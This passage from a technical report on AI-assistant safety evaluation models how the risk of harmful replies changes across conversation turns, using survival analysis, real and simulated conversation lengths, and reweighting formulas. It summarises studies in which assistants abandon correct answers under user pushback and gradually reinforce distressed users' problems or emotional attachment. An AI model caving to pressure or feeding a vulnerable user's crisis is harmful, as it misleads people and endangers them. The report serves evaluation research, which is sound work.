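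Assuming a constant hazard can greatly overestimate the chance of failure in long runs. In the pooled results, about 6.2% of runs failed at the first step. If that hazard had continued for all 20 steps, 72% of runs would have failed by the end. Only 17.6% did, which implies an average hazard of about 0.7% per step after the first. For a model whose hazard peaks twice, a test that stopped at step 10 could lead to an underestimate instead, because it would miss the late rise.

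Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, studied how long models stick to a correct answer when the user pushes back. Each conversation began with a correct answer from one of nine models, followed by up to eight challenges, such as claims of expertise or expressions of disappointment. They counted the first answer inconsistent with the original as a failure and treated conversations that stayed consistent for eight turns as censored. They describe the risk of failure as accelerating over these conversations.

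They also tested an assumption that matters for comparing assistants. The Cox model, a regression model used in survival analysis, assumes proportional hazards, meaning that a given factor multiplies the hazard by the same amount at every turn. If this were true of two assistants, and one had twice the other's hazard at turn 1, it would also have twice the hazard at turn 50, so a short test would be enough to rank them.

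The proportional hazards assumption failed for some of the most important factors. The effect on the hazard of an abrupt change between consecutive user messages varied over the conversation (p = 0.032 in the simpler of two Cox models). Language models differed in how they responded to such changes, and these differences also varied over the conversation (p = 0.003). The effects of message length and of the total change in topic so far showed no clear violation. Statistical models that don't assume proportional hazards predicted failures better, with an integrated Brier score (a measure of prediction error) of about 0.18, compared with 0.34 for the Cox models.

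Bogdanov and colleagues report no such test, but their three shapes also suggest that the ratio between models' hazards isn't constant, because it can't be when one model's risk peaks early and another's also peaks late. The medical data from Jamil and Schmitt gives an example with actual safety failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro's hazard was 1.7 times Grok 4.3's at turn 1, 4.1 times at turn 2 and about 18 times at turn 3. The last ratio is imprecise because only 41 Gemini conversations were still free of failures by then, but the increase is too large for a constant ratio to be plausible.

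Hazards also vary between conversations that have reached the same turn. Li and colleagues built a monitor that used features of the conversation to predict failures within the next two turns. In 140 test conversations, it raised an alert before the failure in 76% of those that failed and a false alert in 19% of those that didn't. A curve that depends only on turn number averages over these differences, and the average would change if users behaved differently.

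### Users whose condition worsens

Adversarial users and trick questions are a poor guide to conversations with someone in distress, who may not want a harmful reply. With a distressed user, the hazard could rise with depth because the assistant's task gets harder. A question about medication doses that would be routine at turn 1 might be alarming at turn 30 if the user mentioned suicidal thoughts at turn 12.

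OpenAI's May 2026 tests measure how often ChatGPT gives the intended safe response when earlier parts of a long conversation change the meaning of a later request. The 50% improvement that OpenAI reported for suicide and self-harm is hard to interpret without the rates before and after. If it is a relative increase, safe responses could have risen from 60% to 90%, which would cut failures by three quarters, or from 20% to 30%, which would cut them by an eighth. OpenAI also gave no conversation lengths or results by turn, so readers can't infer anything about the hazard curve.

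The same post describes safety summaries, short notes that ChatGPT can now keep about signs of serious risk in earlier conversations and use for a limited time in later ones. In tests that spanned several conversations, OpenAI reported that safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. This change affects how turn depth should be counted, because if risk can build up over separate conversations, the chance of harm at the first turn of a new conversation may depend on what the person said in an earlier one.

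Among studies from outside the companies, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) comes closest to measuring how risk changes during conversations with vulnerable users. It tested nine widely used chatbots with simulated users who had various mental health vulnerabilities. Risk typically built up over several turns, often because individually supportive replies kept reinforcing the user's original problem. Many conversations became more concerning as they continued, but the pattern varied with the user's vulnerability and intentions.

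In further experiments around selected worrying turns, the build-up of risk depended on what both the user and the chatbot said. This is evidence against treating depth itself as a cause of harm. The framework's stated method is adversarial red-teaming, a deliberate search for failures, so its simulated users were not meant to be typical even of people in distress.

Simulated users' symptoms often get worse as the conversation goes on, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of turn depth from the effect of severity. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) uses generated user messages for 2,160 scenarios of conditions such as depression, psychosis and addiction. The symptoms worsen over each conversation, with about three to five user messages for each clinical stage. If a chatbot gave worse replies in later turns, the cause could be the length of the conversation,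 the severity of the symptoms, or both.

One way to separate the effects of turn depth and distress is to vary how quickly the user gets worse. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) does this with 30 simulated people in 16-turn conversations. Each person goes through three courses of distress, with and without delusional beliefs, and the delusional and non-delusional versions start with the same calm turns. Researchers can then compare replies at the same turn but different levels of distress. Adding a group of users who stay calm for all 16 turns would show the effect of depth by itself.

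### What curve ordinary use might show

None of these studies measures the hazard in ordinary conversations, where the curve may look different because most people who talk to an assistant aren't trying to obtain something harmful and aren't in a crisis. The overall curve would combine many very low-risk conversations with a few riskier ones, and their proportions would change with depth.

In a made-up example, 99% of conversations are ordinary, with a constant hazard of 0.01% per turn, and 1% involve a vulnerable user, with a constant hazard of 5% per turn. The overall hazard is about 0.06% at turn 1. If every conversation continues for at least 20 turns, it falls to about 0.03% by turn 20, because many of the vulnerable users' conversations have already had their first harm and are no longer counted.

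Now suppose that vulnerable users stay longer. After each turn, an ordinary conversation has an 80% chance of continuing and a vulnerable user's has a 95% chance, whether or not there has been any harm. By turn 20, vulnerable users account for about 9% of the harm-free conversations still going, and the overall hazard has risen to about 0.46%, nearly eight times its starting level. In both versions of the example, the assistant is no more likely to fail at turn 20 than at turn 1 for either group. The overall hazard falls in the earlier version and rises in this one only because the mix of remaining users changes.

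A hazard that rises with turn depth seems more realistic for emotional conversations. Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued for longer after romantic messages, which is consistent with a rising hazard, although all their participants had reported psychological harm. Long conversations of other kinds might be mostly coding or editing, which carry little risk of this type, so the overall hazard could fall with depth. A separate curve for each broad type of conversation would be more informative than a single curve.

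Simulations can't show which pattern is correct, because the tester decides who the users are and how long they stay. *SimAI* (2026), which simulates vulnerable users with psychological models, says its results describe how assistants respond to simulated people. It recommends that future work check them against role-play by experts and, where ethical, data from natural conversations.

A developer with access to real logs could estimate the curve by having a judge label every reply in a random sample of conversations and then applying the Kaplan–Meier method. The sample would have to be very large. In the example where vulnerable users stay longer, only about 157 of 10,000 sampled conversations would reach turn 20 without earlier harm, and on average fewer than one of those would have its first harm at that turn.

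## How long real and simulated conversations are

A high hazard at turn 50 matters in proportion to how many conversations reach turn 50. Most conversations with general-purpose assistants end after one or two turns, while a few continue for hundreds. Published medians range from 1 turn for several general assistants to about 16 for Character.AI, a companion app. The medians differ partly because people use the products differently, and partly because researchers differ in how they count turns, where they decide a conversation ends, and whose conversations they collect.

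### Counting turns and finding the end

Papers define "turn" differently. A conversation in which the user sends five messages and gets five replies has five turns if a turn is a message together with its reply. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts every message separately, so it would record ten. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studies replies that the user then answered, so it would record four.

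These differences are large enough to mislead. Jin and colleagues report a median of 8, which is 4 turns. Biswas and Lin report averages of 6.9 for ShareChat and 3.3 for WildChat, another public collection of chatbot conversations. Their data exclude single-turn conversations, and their counts leave out one turn from each remaining conversation, so their samples actually average about 7.9 and 4.3 turns. The averages for all conversations in the original collections are 4.62 and 2.54.

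Deciding where a conversation ends is harder, because people rarely announce that they have finished. The simplest rule is to count everything in one chat window, or thread, as a conversation, but products differ in what they put in a thread. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) describes a platform that allowed each user only one thread. Threads there averaged 10.8 exchanges and 1.7 separate sessions, so the average conversation was 10.8 exchanges long if each thread counts as a conversation, or about 6.3 if each session does.

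Another rule starts a new session after a period of inactivity. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) tracked when households opened ChatGPT conversations and set the limit at one hour. When a household opened the same conversation twice in a row, the median gap was 13 seconds. When it opened a different conversation before returning to the first, the median gap was about 82 minutes, so more than half of these returns would start a new session under the one-hour limit. A five-hour limit would join some of them to the earlier session. Changing the limit barely affected the study's outcome, how often ChatGPT sent people to other websites, but it could have a bigger effect on session length.

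Some researchers split threads by topic instead. *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026) splits 815 threads from engineers running a demonstration network, because a single thread could cover unrelated problems. The longest segment had 42 exchanges. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) keeps sessions of up to ten user messages whole and divides longer ones where the wording suggests a new topic.

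Splitting threads by topic makes sense for studying individual tasks, but it breaks up many of the longest conversations. It is a poor choice for estimating harm if the assistant still has the earlier messages in its context after the topic changes, because they can affect its replies. A simulated conversation normally starts with an empty history and runs in a single thread, so in a product without memory, the closest real match is a whole thread.

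### Logs from general-purpose assistants

*WildChat* is the obvious starting point for an outside evaluator. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their chats. Between April 2023 and the end of April 2024, they collected about 1.04 million conversations, averaging 2.54 turns. About 59% had a single turn and 3.7% had more than ten. These longer conversations account for at least 16% of all turns, because each has at least 11.

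The service logged individual requests, so the researchers had to reconstruct the conversations. They matched requests by the text of the earlier conversation, the internet address and technical details of the browser. Some people's addresses changed partway through a conversation, so the researchers relaxed the matching rule. Any match they missed would have split one long conversation into two shorter ones.

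A bigger concern is that WildChat's users may be unusual. People who know that researchers will publish their chats may avoid private subjects, including the emotional conversations that matter most for some harms. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared the expanded WildChat-4.8M collection with logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat users resembled Copilot's most active users.

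Bing Copilot's heavy users sent more messages per conversation than its occasional users, which suggests that WildChat's lengths are too high. But WildChat-4.8M contains many near-identical prompts that probably came from automated programs, especially in its later months. If most of these are single requests, they make conversations look shorter. The two biases could partly cancel out, so it isn't clear whether WildChat overstates or understates typical length.

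The Copilot data has the advantage that users didn't volunteer their conversations for publication. Hicke and Tomlinson randomly sampled about 1,000 conversations a day from April to September 2024. These conversations averaged 2.3 turns, calculated by dividing the number of messages by the number of conversations. A second sample, which deliberately included many heavy users, averaged 3.0.

The daily sample isn't fully representative because it excludes anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months. The researchers wanted to follow people from their first conversation. The number of user messages per conversation also rose by about half during the six months, while users moved from simple factual questions to more complex tasks. A length distribution can therefore go out of date quickly, even for the same product.

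ShareChat has longer conversations, with an average of 4.62 turns and a median of 2. Yan and colleagues collected them from public chat links they found through the Internet Archive. ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations average about twice as many turns as WildChat's. Some conversations on the five platforms in ShareChat have hundreds of turns, which helps explain why the averages are so far above the medians.

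Yan and colleagues expect people to share successful, interesting or novel chats more often than routine tasks and failures. Shared conversations are probably longer as a result, but the dataset can't show by how much. Sharing seems to filter content too, since OpenAI's moderation tool flagged a larger proportion of chatbot replies in WildChat (5.2%) than in ShareChat. Later turns may also be missing from some conversations because people shared the link partway through.

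Jin and colleagues have newer data, covering models including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, but they paid people to take part. Each participant chose two tasks, had ten minutes for each, and wrote down their thoughts while chatting. Those conditions could easily change how long a conversation lasts.

Researchers also filter their data in ways that affect length. To test simulated users, Mehri, Laban and colleagues kept only real conversations with at least four user messages (*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, 2026). That rule would exclude more than half of WildChat.

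### Companion apps

Conversations with companion chatbots appear to be much longer, although the samples are small. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, analysed transcripts donated by Character.AI and Replika users. They appear to count each message as a turn. After conversion, Character.AI conversations have a median of 16 turns and a mean of 32, while Replika conversations have a median of 15 and a mean of 282.

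A few very long transcripts raise the Replika average. The 47 Replika transcripts come from 45 people, so many may contain a person's whole history with the app. Chu and colleagues also kept only 145 of the 553 donated transcripts, after removing very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. The medians therefore don't describe ordinary use of either app, where short chats and role-play may be common.

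The following table converts the main figures to the same unit. Averages for Bing Copilot and ThoughtTrace come from dividing published totals.

| Product or dataset | Period | Conversations | Median turns | Mean turns | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 2023–2024 | 1.04 million | 1 | 2.5 | Users agreed to publication |
| Bing Copilot | April–September 2024 | 175,061 | Not given | 2.3 | Excludes established users |
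| ShareChat: ChatGPT | 2023–2025 | 102,740 | 2 | 5.3 | Users chose what to share |
| ShareChat: Claude | Not given | 946 | 2 | 4.5 | Users chose what to share |
| ShareChat: Gemini | 2024–2025 | 7,402 | 1 | 4.9 | Users chose what to share |
| ShareChat: Grok | 2024–2025 | 14,415 | 1 | 3.7 | Users chose what to share |
| ShareChat: Perplexity | 2023–2025 | 17,305 | 1 | 1.4 | Users chose what to share |
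| ThoughtTrace (20 models) | Published 2026 | 2,155 | 4 | 4.0 | Paid tasks with a time limit |
| Character.AI | Published 2026 | 98 | 16 | 32 | Donated; short chats removed |
| Replika | Published 2026 | 47 | 15 | 282 | Donated; may be whole histories |

Gemini conversations on ShareChat average close to 5 turns, yet at least half have only one. Evaluators also need upper percentiles, which are much harder to find than averages. In WildChat, 3.7% of conversations have more than ten turns, but this figure doesn't show how many reached 50 or 100.

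*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) measures companion use by person, covering 130 people who supplied their Character.AI or Replika histories from 2023 to 2025. The median was 47 turns per person and the average was 439. If each message counts as a turn, which seems likely, that is about 24 and 220 exchanges. Among the 63 people whose histories had usable timestamps, the median history covered 0.1 days and the average 92 days. Many people seem to have tried a companion briefly, while a few used one for months.

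*RealCompanion* (2026) shows that some users can send far more messages than others. Its ten participants contributed from 115 to 12,627 messages each, and two of them supplied 73% of the total. The heaviest user exchanged about 133 messages per active day, or roughly 66 turns.

Even a large collection of companion chats may not be useful for measuring conversation length. *AICompanionBench* (2026) has 43,851 snippets of Replika conversations, all taken from screenshots posted on Reddit. The number of messages in a snippet depends on how much of the chat the person captured, so the snippet doesn't show when the conversation began or ended.

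### Memory across conversations

Counting turns within one conversation can greatly understate how much someone has used an assistant. A person who has one five-turn conversation every day for 30 days has had 150 turns with the assistant, even though their longest conversation has only five.

An assistant without memory starts from the same position each day, although the person may have changed. If the assistant remembers earlier conversations, its first reply on day 30 can depend on the previous 145 turns. A tester who simulates five-turn conversations with an empty memory would test only the first day.

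Frequent users can send many messages in total without having any long conversations. The logs behind *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* contain more than 1.1 million messages from 2,626 US users of ChatGPT and Gemini over four months in 2025. That is an average of about 105 messages per person per month, the equivalent of roughly 40 conversations of WildChat's average length. These users were paid volunteers, and a few heavy users may have raised the average.

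There is some evidence that an assistant's behaviour can shift over several conversations. Chu and colleagues also analysed a study in which 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 each week for four weeks, using a version that remembered earlier sessions. The median conversation had 15 turns. As the weeks passed, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions. When the distress had no outside trigger, it also became more likely to set boundaries or refer people to outside help, and less likely to push back on what they said.

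The results don't establish that memory caused the change, because everyone used the version with memory and people may have changed what they disclosed. The change also isn't clearly harmful, since a referral can be the right response. But a test that starts every conversation from scratch could miss shifts like this one. Memory can also make an assistant safer, which is the purpose of OpenAI's safety summaries for ChatGPT.

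For a product with memory, evaluators should therefore measure turns per person over a stated period as well as turns per conversation.

### Nubank's real and simulated customers

Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues directly compared real and simulated conversations with the same assistants. Their November 2026 preprint, *Screen Before You Serve*, covers a chatbot at Nubank, a digital bank, that helped customers in Brazil with card deliveries. Some of the authors work for Nubank and others for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe, the simulator they tested.

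The researchers took 1,000 production conversations from each of four versions of the chatbot and used Snowglobe to simulate another 250 with each version. Snowglobe generates simulated customers with different problems and communication styles, who respond to what the chatbot says. When the chatbot tries to look up a delivery or change an address, Snowglobe supplies an invented result, so the test never accesses real accounts. A conversation ends when the simulated customer has achieved their goal, when the goal appears unreachable, or when the simulation reaches a limit.

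The simulated conversations were much longer.

| Measure | Production | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Median user turns | 3 | 6 |
| Conversations with at most 2 user turns | 36.8% | 16.4% |
| Conversations with at least 6 user turns | 24.0% | 55.0% |
| Conversations with at least 8 user turns | 10.6% | 25.2% |
| Median words from the user | 19 | 111 |
| Conversations with at most 50 words from the user | 89.0% | 22.4% |
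| Conversations with at least 200 words from the user | 0.1% | 14.9% |

Of the simulated conversations, 25.2% stopped at exactly eight user turns, which was the cap. Some would have ended there anyway, but others might have continued. The cap doesn't affect the simulated median of 6, but it hides how long the longest conversations would have been.

The simulation therefore produced too many conversations of six to eight turns and none of the longer ones found in production, where the 95th percentile was ten turns. Raising the cap would allow longer conversations, but it would probably make the simulated average even less realistic.

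The simulated conversations didn't match the real ones in length, even though the researchers had set aside another 4,000 production conversations for configuring the simulators. This may be because real customers can leave whenever they like, while Snowglobe's simulated customers pursue a goal until they reach it or it looks hopeless. Of the real customers, 24.3% sent only one message.

Simulated customers also wrote far more per turn than real ones. Dividing the median word count by the median number of turns gives a rough estimate of about 18 words per turn for simulated customers and 6 for real ones. A chatbot's task is easier in some respects when the first message contains a full explanation than when the customer sends a few words at a time.

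Seven experts who knew the product could often tell real conversations from simulated ones. They looked at 50 of each without labels and correctly identified 42 of the real ones and 35 of the simulated ones. They mistook the other 15 simulated conversations for real.

The researchers also tested whether the simulation could rank the four versions. A judge model checked each conversation for five types of failure, such as mishandling a card replacement or giving needlessly long replies. The scores below are average failure rates across the five checks, so lower is better. The last column comes from a simpler simulator, in which one language model plays the customer and another invents the results of account lookups.

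| Chatbot version | Production | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.408 | 0.331 | 0.453 |
| 2 | 0.437 | 0.556 | 0.432 |
| 3 | 0.363 | 0.338 | 0.379 |
| 4 | 0.297 | 0.303 | 0.457 |

Snowglobe correctly ranked version 4 best and version 2 worst, but it reversed versions 1 and 3. Its scores had a 0.74 correlation with the production scores. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.67. The simpler simulator ranked the best version last, with a correlation of −0.09 and a tau of −0.33.

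These agreement figures are weaker evidence than they look because there are only four versions. A tau of 0.67 means that one of the six possible pairs was in the wrong order, and a random ranking would do at least that well one time in six. Snowglobe's choices of the best and worst versions were more stable. Across repeated resamplings of the conversations, version 4 came out best 97% of the time and version 2 came out worst every time.

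The failure rates themselves were less accurate. The largest gap was for version 2, whose failure rate was 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 in production. From version 2 to version 4, the rate fell by 0.253 in Snowglobe's simulation, nearly twice the 0.140 drop in production.

Alcobaça and colleagues don't report reweighting the simulated conversations by length, so their results don't show how much length contributed to these errors. Length probably doesn't explain all of them. If longer conversations produced more failures, the simulated scores would be too high for every version, but they are too low for versions 1 and 3. Some of the checks also concern conciseness, which may depend on how customers write as well as how long they stay.

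Nubank used the simulations to choose which changes to test on real customers. In simulations of a successor chatbot that handled more kinds of card requests, the rate of unnecessary transfers to a human fell from 22.4% in the first version to 16.0% in the fifth. In a live experiment, the share of sessions this chatbot resolved without a request for human support was 4.9 percentage points higher than the card-delivery chatbot's, and its customer-recommendation score was 36.69 points higher. The team later screened 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. In a live test, the configuration it selected raised the share of sessions resolved without human support by a further 8.82 points.

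These results support using simulations to find promising candidates. They don't validate the simulated failure rates, because the live experiments measured different outcomes. The study is also about customer service quality, so it can't show whether harmful replies would be as easy to rank.

### Choosing a length distribution

For a general-purpose assistant, an outside evaluator could use WildChat as the main distribution and ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations as an alternative with longer conversations. Both collections contain individual conversations, so the evaluator can calculate the share of conversations at each length instead of relying on published averages. With WildChat-4.8M, it makes sense to remove the templated prompts first, or to stop at August 2024 as Hicke and Tomlinson do in their main analysis.

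The choice of dataset can change the estimate a lot. If the hazard is a constant 0.1% per turn, WildChat's average length implies an any-turn rate of about 0.25%, while the ChatGPT conversations on ShareChat imply up to 0.53%. An evaluator who finds a gap like this should report both estimates, since neither dataset is a random sample of current users.

ShareChat's Perplexity conversations are a better match for an AI search service, where most people ask one question and leave. For customer service, the Nubank figures give a usable, if rough, distribution:

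- 24.3% of conversations have one user turn.
- 12.5% have two.
- 39.2% have three to five.
- 13.4% have six or seven.
- 10.6% have eight or more.

The lengths of the card-delivery conversations might not fit even another type of request at the same bank. The researchers compared these conversations with 226 production conversations on other topics. None of the 226 had just one user turn, and only 4.0% had eight or more. The researchers have no record of how the 226 were selected from a larger sample, so the difference may not be reliable. A company with a different service would do better to count the turns in its own conversations.

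Companion apps are the hardest case. The medians from Chu and colleagues suggest that a test should run well beyond ten turns, but 145 selected transcripts can't provide credible weights for millions of users. An evaluator could report separate results for short, medium and very long histories instead of combining them into a single rate. Estimating the share of people with very long histories requires different methods, because a few users can dominate the total.

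Hicke and Tomlinson had access to randomly sampled Microsoft Copilot logs, but they report the number of user messages per conversation relative to the first day of the study or to people active on only one day. Readers can work out an average from the totals, but not the median or the share of conversations above 50 turns. For privacy reasons, Microsoft can't publish the conversations, but a table of how many ended after each number of turns would reveal much less about individuals. Separate tables for emotional conversations, and for total turns per person per month, would be even more useful for estimating harm.

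## Reweighting simulated conversations to real lengths

An evaluator who knows how long real conversations are can correct a simulated harm rate in two ways. Post-stratification takes simulated conversations at whatever length they ended and gives more weight to lengths that are too rare in the simulation. The hazard method runs every simulated conversation for many turns, estimates the hazard at each turn, and weights the harm at that turn by the share of real conversations that reach it. The only real-world data either method needs is a count of real conversations by number of turns.

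### Post-stratification by length

Survey researchers use post-stratification when the people who answered differ from the population. *Post-Stratification Challenges* (Junker, 2012) gives a fictional example in which a university asks 100 students how many hours they work each week, and 20 reply. Men studying liberal arts are 19% of the university but only 10% of the replies, so each of their answers gets a weight of 19 ÷ 10, or 1.9. Male engineers are overrepresented in the replies, so each of their answers gets a weight of 0.77. Weighting changes the average only from 30.05 hours to 29.91, but the change could be large if the sample were very different from the population.

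For conversations, the groups are ranges of length. Let *q* be the share of simulated conversations in a group, *p* the share of real ones, and *r* the share of the group's simulated conversations that contain harm. Each simulated conversation gets a length weight of *p* ÷ *q*, and the weighted harm rate is

Σ *p* × *r*,

where Σ means adding up over the groups. The simulated shares drop out of the total, because a group that is twice as common in the simulation as in reality has each of its conversations count half.

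The table applies this reweighting to the lengths of Nubank's real and simulated customer service conversations. The harm rates are invented because the bank's checks measured service quality rather than harm.

| Turns | Simulated share, *q* | Real share, *p* | Length weight | Harm rate, *r* | Contribution before weighting | Contribution after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 16.4% | 36.8% | 2.24 | 0.5% | 0.08% | 0.18% |
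| 3–5 | 28.6% | 39.2% | 1.37 | 1% | 0.29% | 0.39% |
| 6–7 | 29.8% | 13.4% | 0.45 | 3% | 0.89% | 0.40% |
| 8 or more | 25.2% | 10.6% | 0.42 | 6% | 1.51% | 0.64% |
| All | 100% | 100% | | | 2.77% | 1.61% |

Weighting the simulated conversations lowers the predicted number of harmful conversations from about 27,700 to about 16,100 per million. Most of the difference comes from the group of longest conversations, which is more than twice as common in the simulation as in production.

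The evaluator must choose how wide to make the groups. Within the 3–5 turn group, most simulated conversations might have five turns and most real ones three, and the weights would not correct that difference. Narrower groups fix this but contain fewer conversations, so their harm rates are noisier.

Post-stratification assumes that simulated conversations in each group are harmful as often as real ones of the same length. In machine learning, *p* ÷ *q* is called an importance weight. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the equivalent assumption, that cases with the same observed features have the same chance of each outcome in both populations. If simulated customers are more hostile than real ones at every length, the weighted rate will still be too high. Mixing in deliberate attacks would make this worse. Alcobaça and colleagues recommend keeping runs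 that represent the usual mix of requests separate from those that probe for a particular weakness.

The judge's mistakes also need correcting before the weights go on, because a judge may be less accurate on long transcripts than on short ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same weighted sum for a model's overall failure rate and gives the judge its own error rates in each group. Suppose the judge catches every harm but wrongly flags 4% of harmless conversations of eight or more turns. It would then flag 9.8% of that group instead of 6%, and the weighted estimate would rise from 1.61% to about 2.0%. If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates from human labels, the true rate in a group is

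(flagged rate − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate).

### Effective sample size and the error of the estimate

Uneven weights usually make an estimate less precise, because a few conversations count for a lot. The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed a simple measure of this in 1965:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size of 1,000 conversations is 1,000 if they all have the same weight, and close to 1 if one conversation has nearly all the weight. Length weights average 1 over the simulated sample, so the formula simplifies to the number of conversations divided by Σ(*p*² ÷ *q*). For Nubank's lengths, that sum is 0.826 + 0.537 + 0.060 + 0.045 = 1.468, so the 1,000 conversations simulated with Snowglobe would have an effective sample size of about 681, or 68% of the original number.

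Kish's formula uses only the weights. It assumes that harm varies by the same amount in every group, which is false when some groups have much higher harm rates than others. The variance of the weighted estimate takes the harm rates into account:

variance = Σ *p*² × *r* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*,

where *n* is the number of simulated conversations in the group. This treats the group sizes as fixed at whatever the simulation produced. Valliant, in *Post Stratification and Conditional Variance Estimation*, mentions arguments for doing so instead of averaging over all the ways the sample might have been divided.

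With 1,000 simulated conversations, the standard error in the example is 0.37 percentage points, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9% to 2.3%. A random sample of 1,000 conversations with real lengths would have a standard error of 0.40 points. The weighted sample is slightly more precise, equivalent to about 1,160 conversations with real lengths, whereas Kish's formula gives 681. This is because the simulation happened to include a larger share of long conversations than real usage does, and the harm rate is hardest to estimate for long conversations.

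The opposite can also happen. If the harm rates were 6%, 3%, 1% and 0.5% from the shortest group to the longest, the weighted sample would be worth only about 550 conversations. Kish's figure is a useful warning about uneven weights, but an evaluator should report the actual standard error.

Rare harms in the short group cause another problem. One additional harmful conversation of one or two turns raises the estimate by 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.04 for an eight-turn one. At a harm rate of 0.5%, the 164 short conversations have a 44% chance of containing no harm at all. The variance formula would then assign no error to the group's estimated rate of zero. But zero harms in 164 conversations is compatible with a rate of up to about 1.8%, which would add 0.67 points to the overall estimate.

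A bootstrap gives a confidence interval without a variance formula. The evaluator resamples the 1,000 simulated conversations by drawing 1,000 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once, then recalculates the group shares, the length weights and the weighted harm rate. After thousands of resamples, the middle 95% of the weighted harm rates is the 95% confidence interval. Alcobaça and colleagues used 10,000 resamples for their unweighted failure rates and kept all five check results for a conversation together.

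The bootstrap should draw whole conversations, because turns in the same conversation aren't independent. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examined 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations for signs of psychological risk, such as claiming emotions or reinforcing the user's attachment. After a reply that reinforced attachment, the next reply did so 7.3 times as often as the average reply, and for claims of emotion the ratio was about 3.6. Drawing individual turns would treat these repeats as independent evidence and make the interval too narrow.

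Recalculating the weights in each draw matters because the simulated shares would vary if someone reran the simulation. Junker also recalculates the weights when using the jackknife, a related method that leaves out one observation at a time. But the bootstrap has the same limitation as the variance formula, because if the short group contains no harm, no draw from it will contain any.

The shares of real conversations at each length are also estimates. If they come from a random sample of 4,000 conversations, as in the Nubank study, their error adds almost nothing here, so the standard error stays at 0.37 points. Lengths from an unrepresentative dataset are a much bigger concern, and this kind of confidence interval doesn't include that error.

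### The hazard method

Post-stratification uses only simulations that ended after one or two turns to estimate what happens in two-turn conversations. The hazard method also uses longer simulations, because a ten-turn simulation still shows what happened in its first two turns.

Let *L* be the length of a real conversation and *P*(*L* ≥ *t*) the share of real conversations that reach turn *t*. As before, *h*(*t*) is the hazard at turn *t* and *S*(*t* − 1) is the share of conversations still free of harm after the previous turn. If every conversation kept going, a share *S*(*t* − 1) × *h*(*t*) would have its first harm at turn *t*. Only conversations that last that long can be harmed there, so the any-turn rate in real use is

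*R* = Σ *P*(*L* ≥ *t*) × *S*(*t* − 1) × *h*(*t*),

added up over all turns.

In this invented example, no real conversation lasts more than four turns.

| Turn | Real conversations that reach it | Hazard | Free of harm before it | First harm here if all continue | Contribution to the real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.2% | 100% | 0.200% | 0.200% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.200% | 0.120% |
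| 3 | 40% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0.398% | 0.159% |
| 4 | 25% | 0.8% | 99.2% | 0.794% | 0.198% |
| All | | | | 1.59% | 0.68% |

If every conversation ran for four turns, 1.59% would contain harm, but with real lengths the rate is 0.68%. The hazard at turn 4 is four times that at turn 1, but the two turns contribute about equally to this rate because only a quarter of conversations reach turn 4.

Averaging the any-turn rates at each length, weighted by the share of conversations that end there, gives the same answer. In the example, 40% of conversations end after one turn, 20% after two, 15% after three and 25% after four. The any-turn rates at those lengths are 0.20%, 0.40%, 0.80% and 1.59%, so the weighted average is again 0.68%.

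*R* is even simpler to calculate when every simulation runs to the full length. For each harmful run, the evaluator finds the turn of the first harm and looks up the share of real conversations that reach that turn. *R* is the sum of these shares divided by the total number of runs. With Nubank's real lengths, a run whose first harm came at turn 1 would count as 1, one at turn 3 as 0.63, and one at turn 8 as 0.11. If some runs stop early, the evaluator can instead estimate the hazards with the Kaplan–Meier estimator.

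Few runs may remain at the deepest turns, which would make the hazard estimates there noisy. Bogdanov and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that gives each step its own baseline and lets the model family and experimental conditions raise or lower the log-odds of failure. An evaluator testing several assistants could use the same approach to pool data across them. The simplest version assumes that the difference in log-odds between two assistants is the same at every turn. Hazards crossed and diverged in earlier studies, which is a reason to check that assumption before relying on it.

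### Choosing between the methods

The hazard method gives results for many products from one set of simulations. Suppose the same assistant runs in a companion app, where 100%, 95%, 90% and 85% of conversations reach turns 1, 2, 3 and 4, and none goes further. The same hazards would give an any-turn rate of 1.42%. Post-stratification can also use another product's real length shares, but it needs enough simulated conversations in each length group.

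Reusing long runs doesn't necessarily reduce the number of turns needed for a given precision. In the four-turn example, 1,000 full runs use 4,000 turns and give a standard error of 0.195 percentage points. Real conversations average 2.25 turns, so 4,000 turns would cover about 1,780 simulated conversations with real lengths, and their standard error would also be about 0.195 points. Each full run provides more information, but in this example it uses proportionally more turns.

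The main weakness of the hazard method is its assumption that early turns look the same whether or not the user will stay. Someone with a quick factual question may leave after one turn, while someone in distress may stay for fifty, and their first turns could carry very different risks. We can't learn about the second conversation by running the first for fifty turns, and averaging the two at every turn can give the wrong rate for both short and long conversations.

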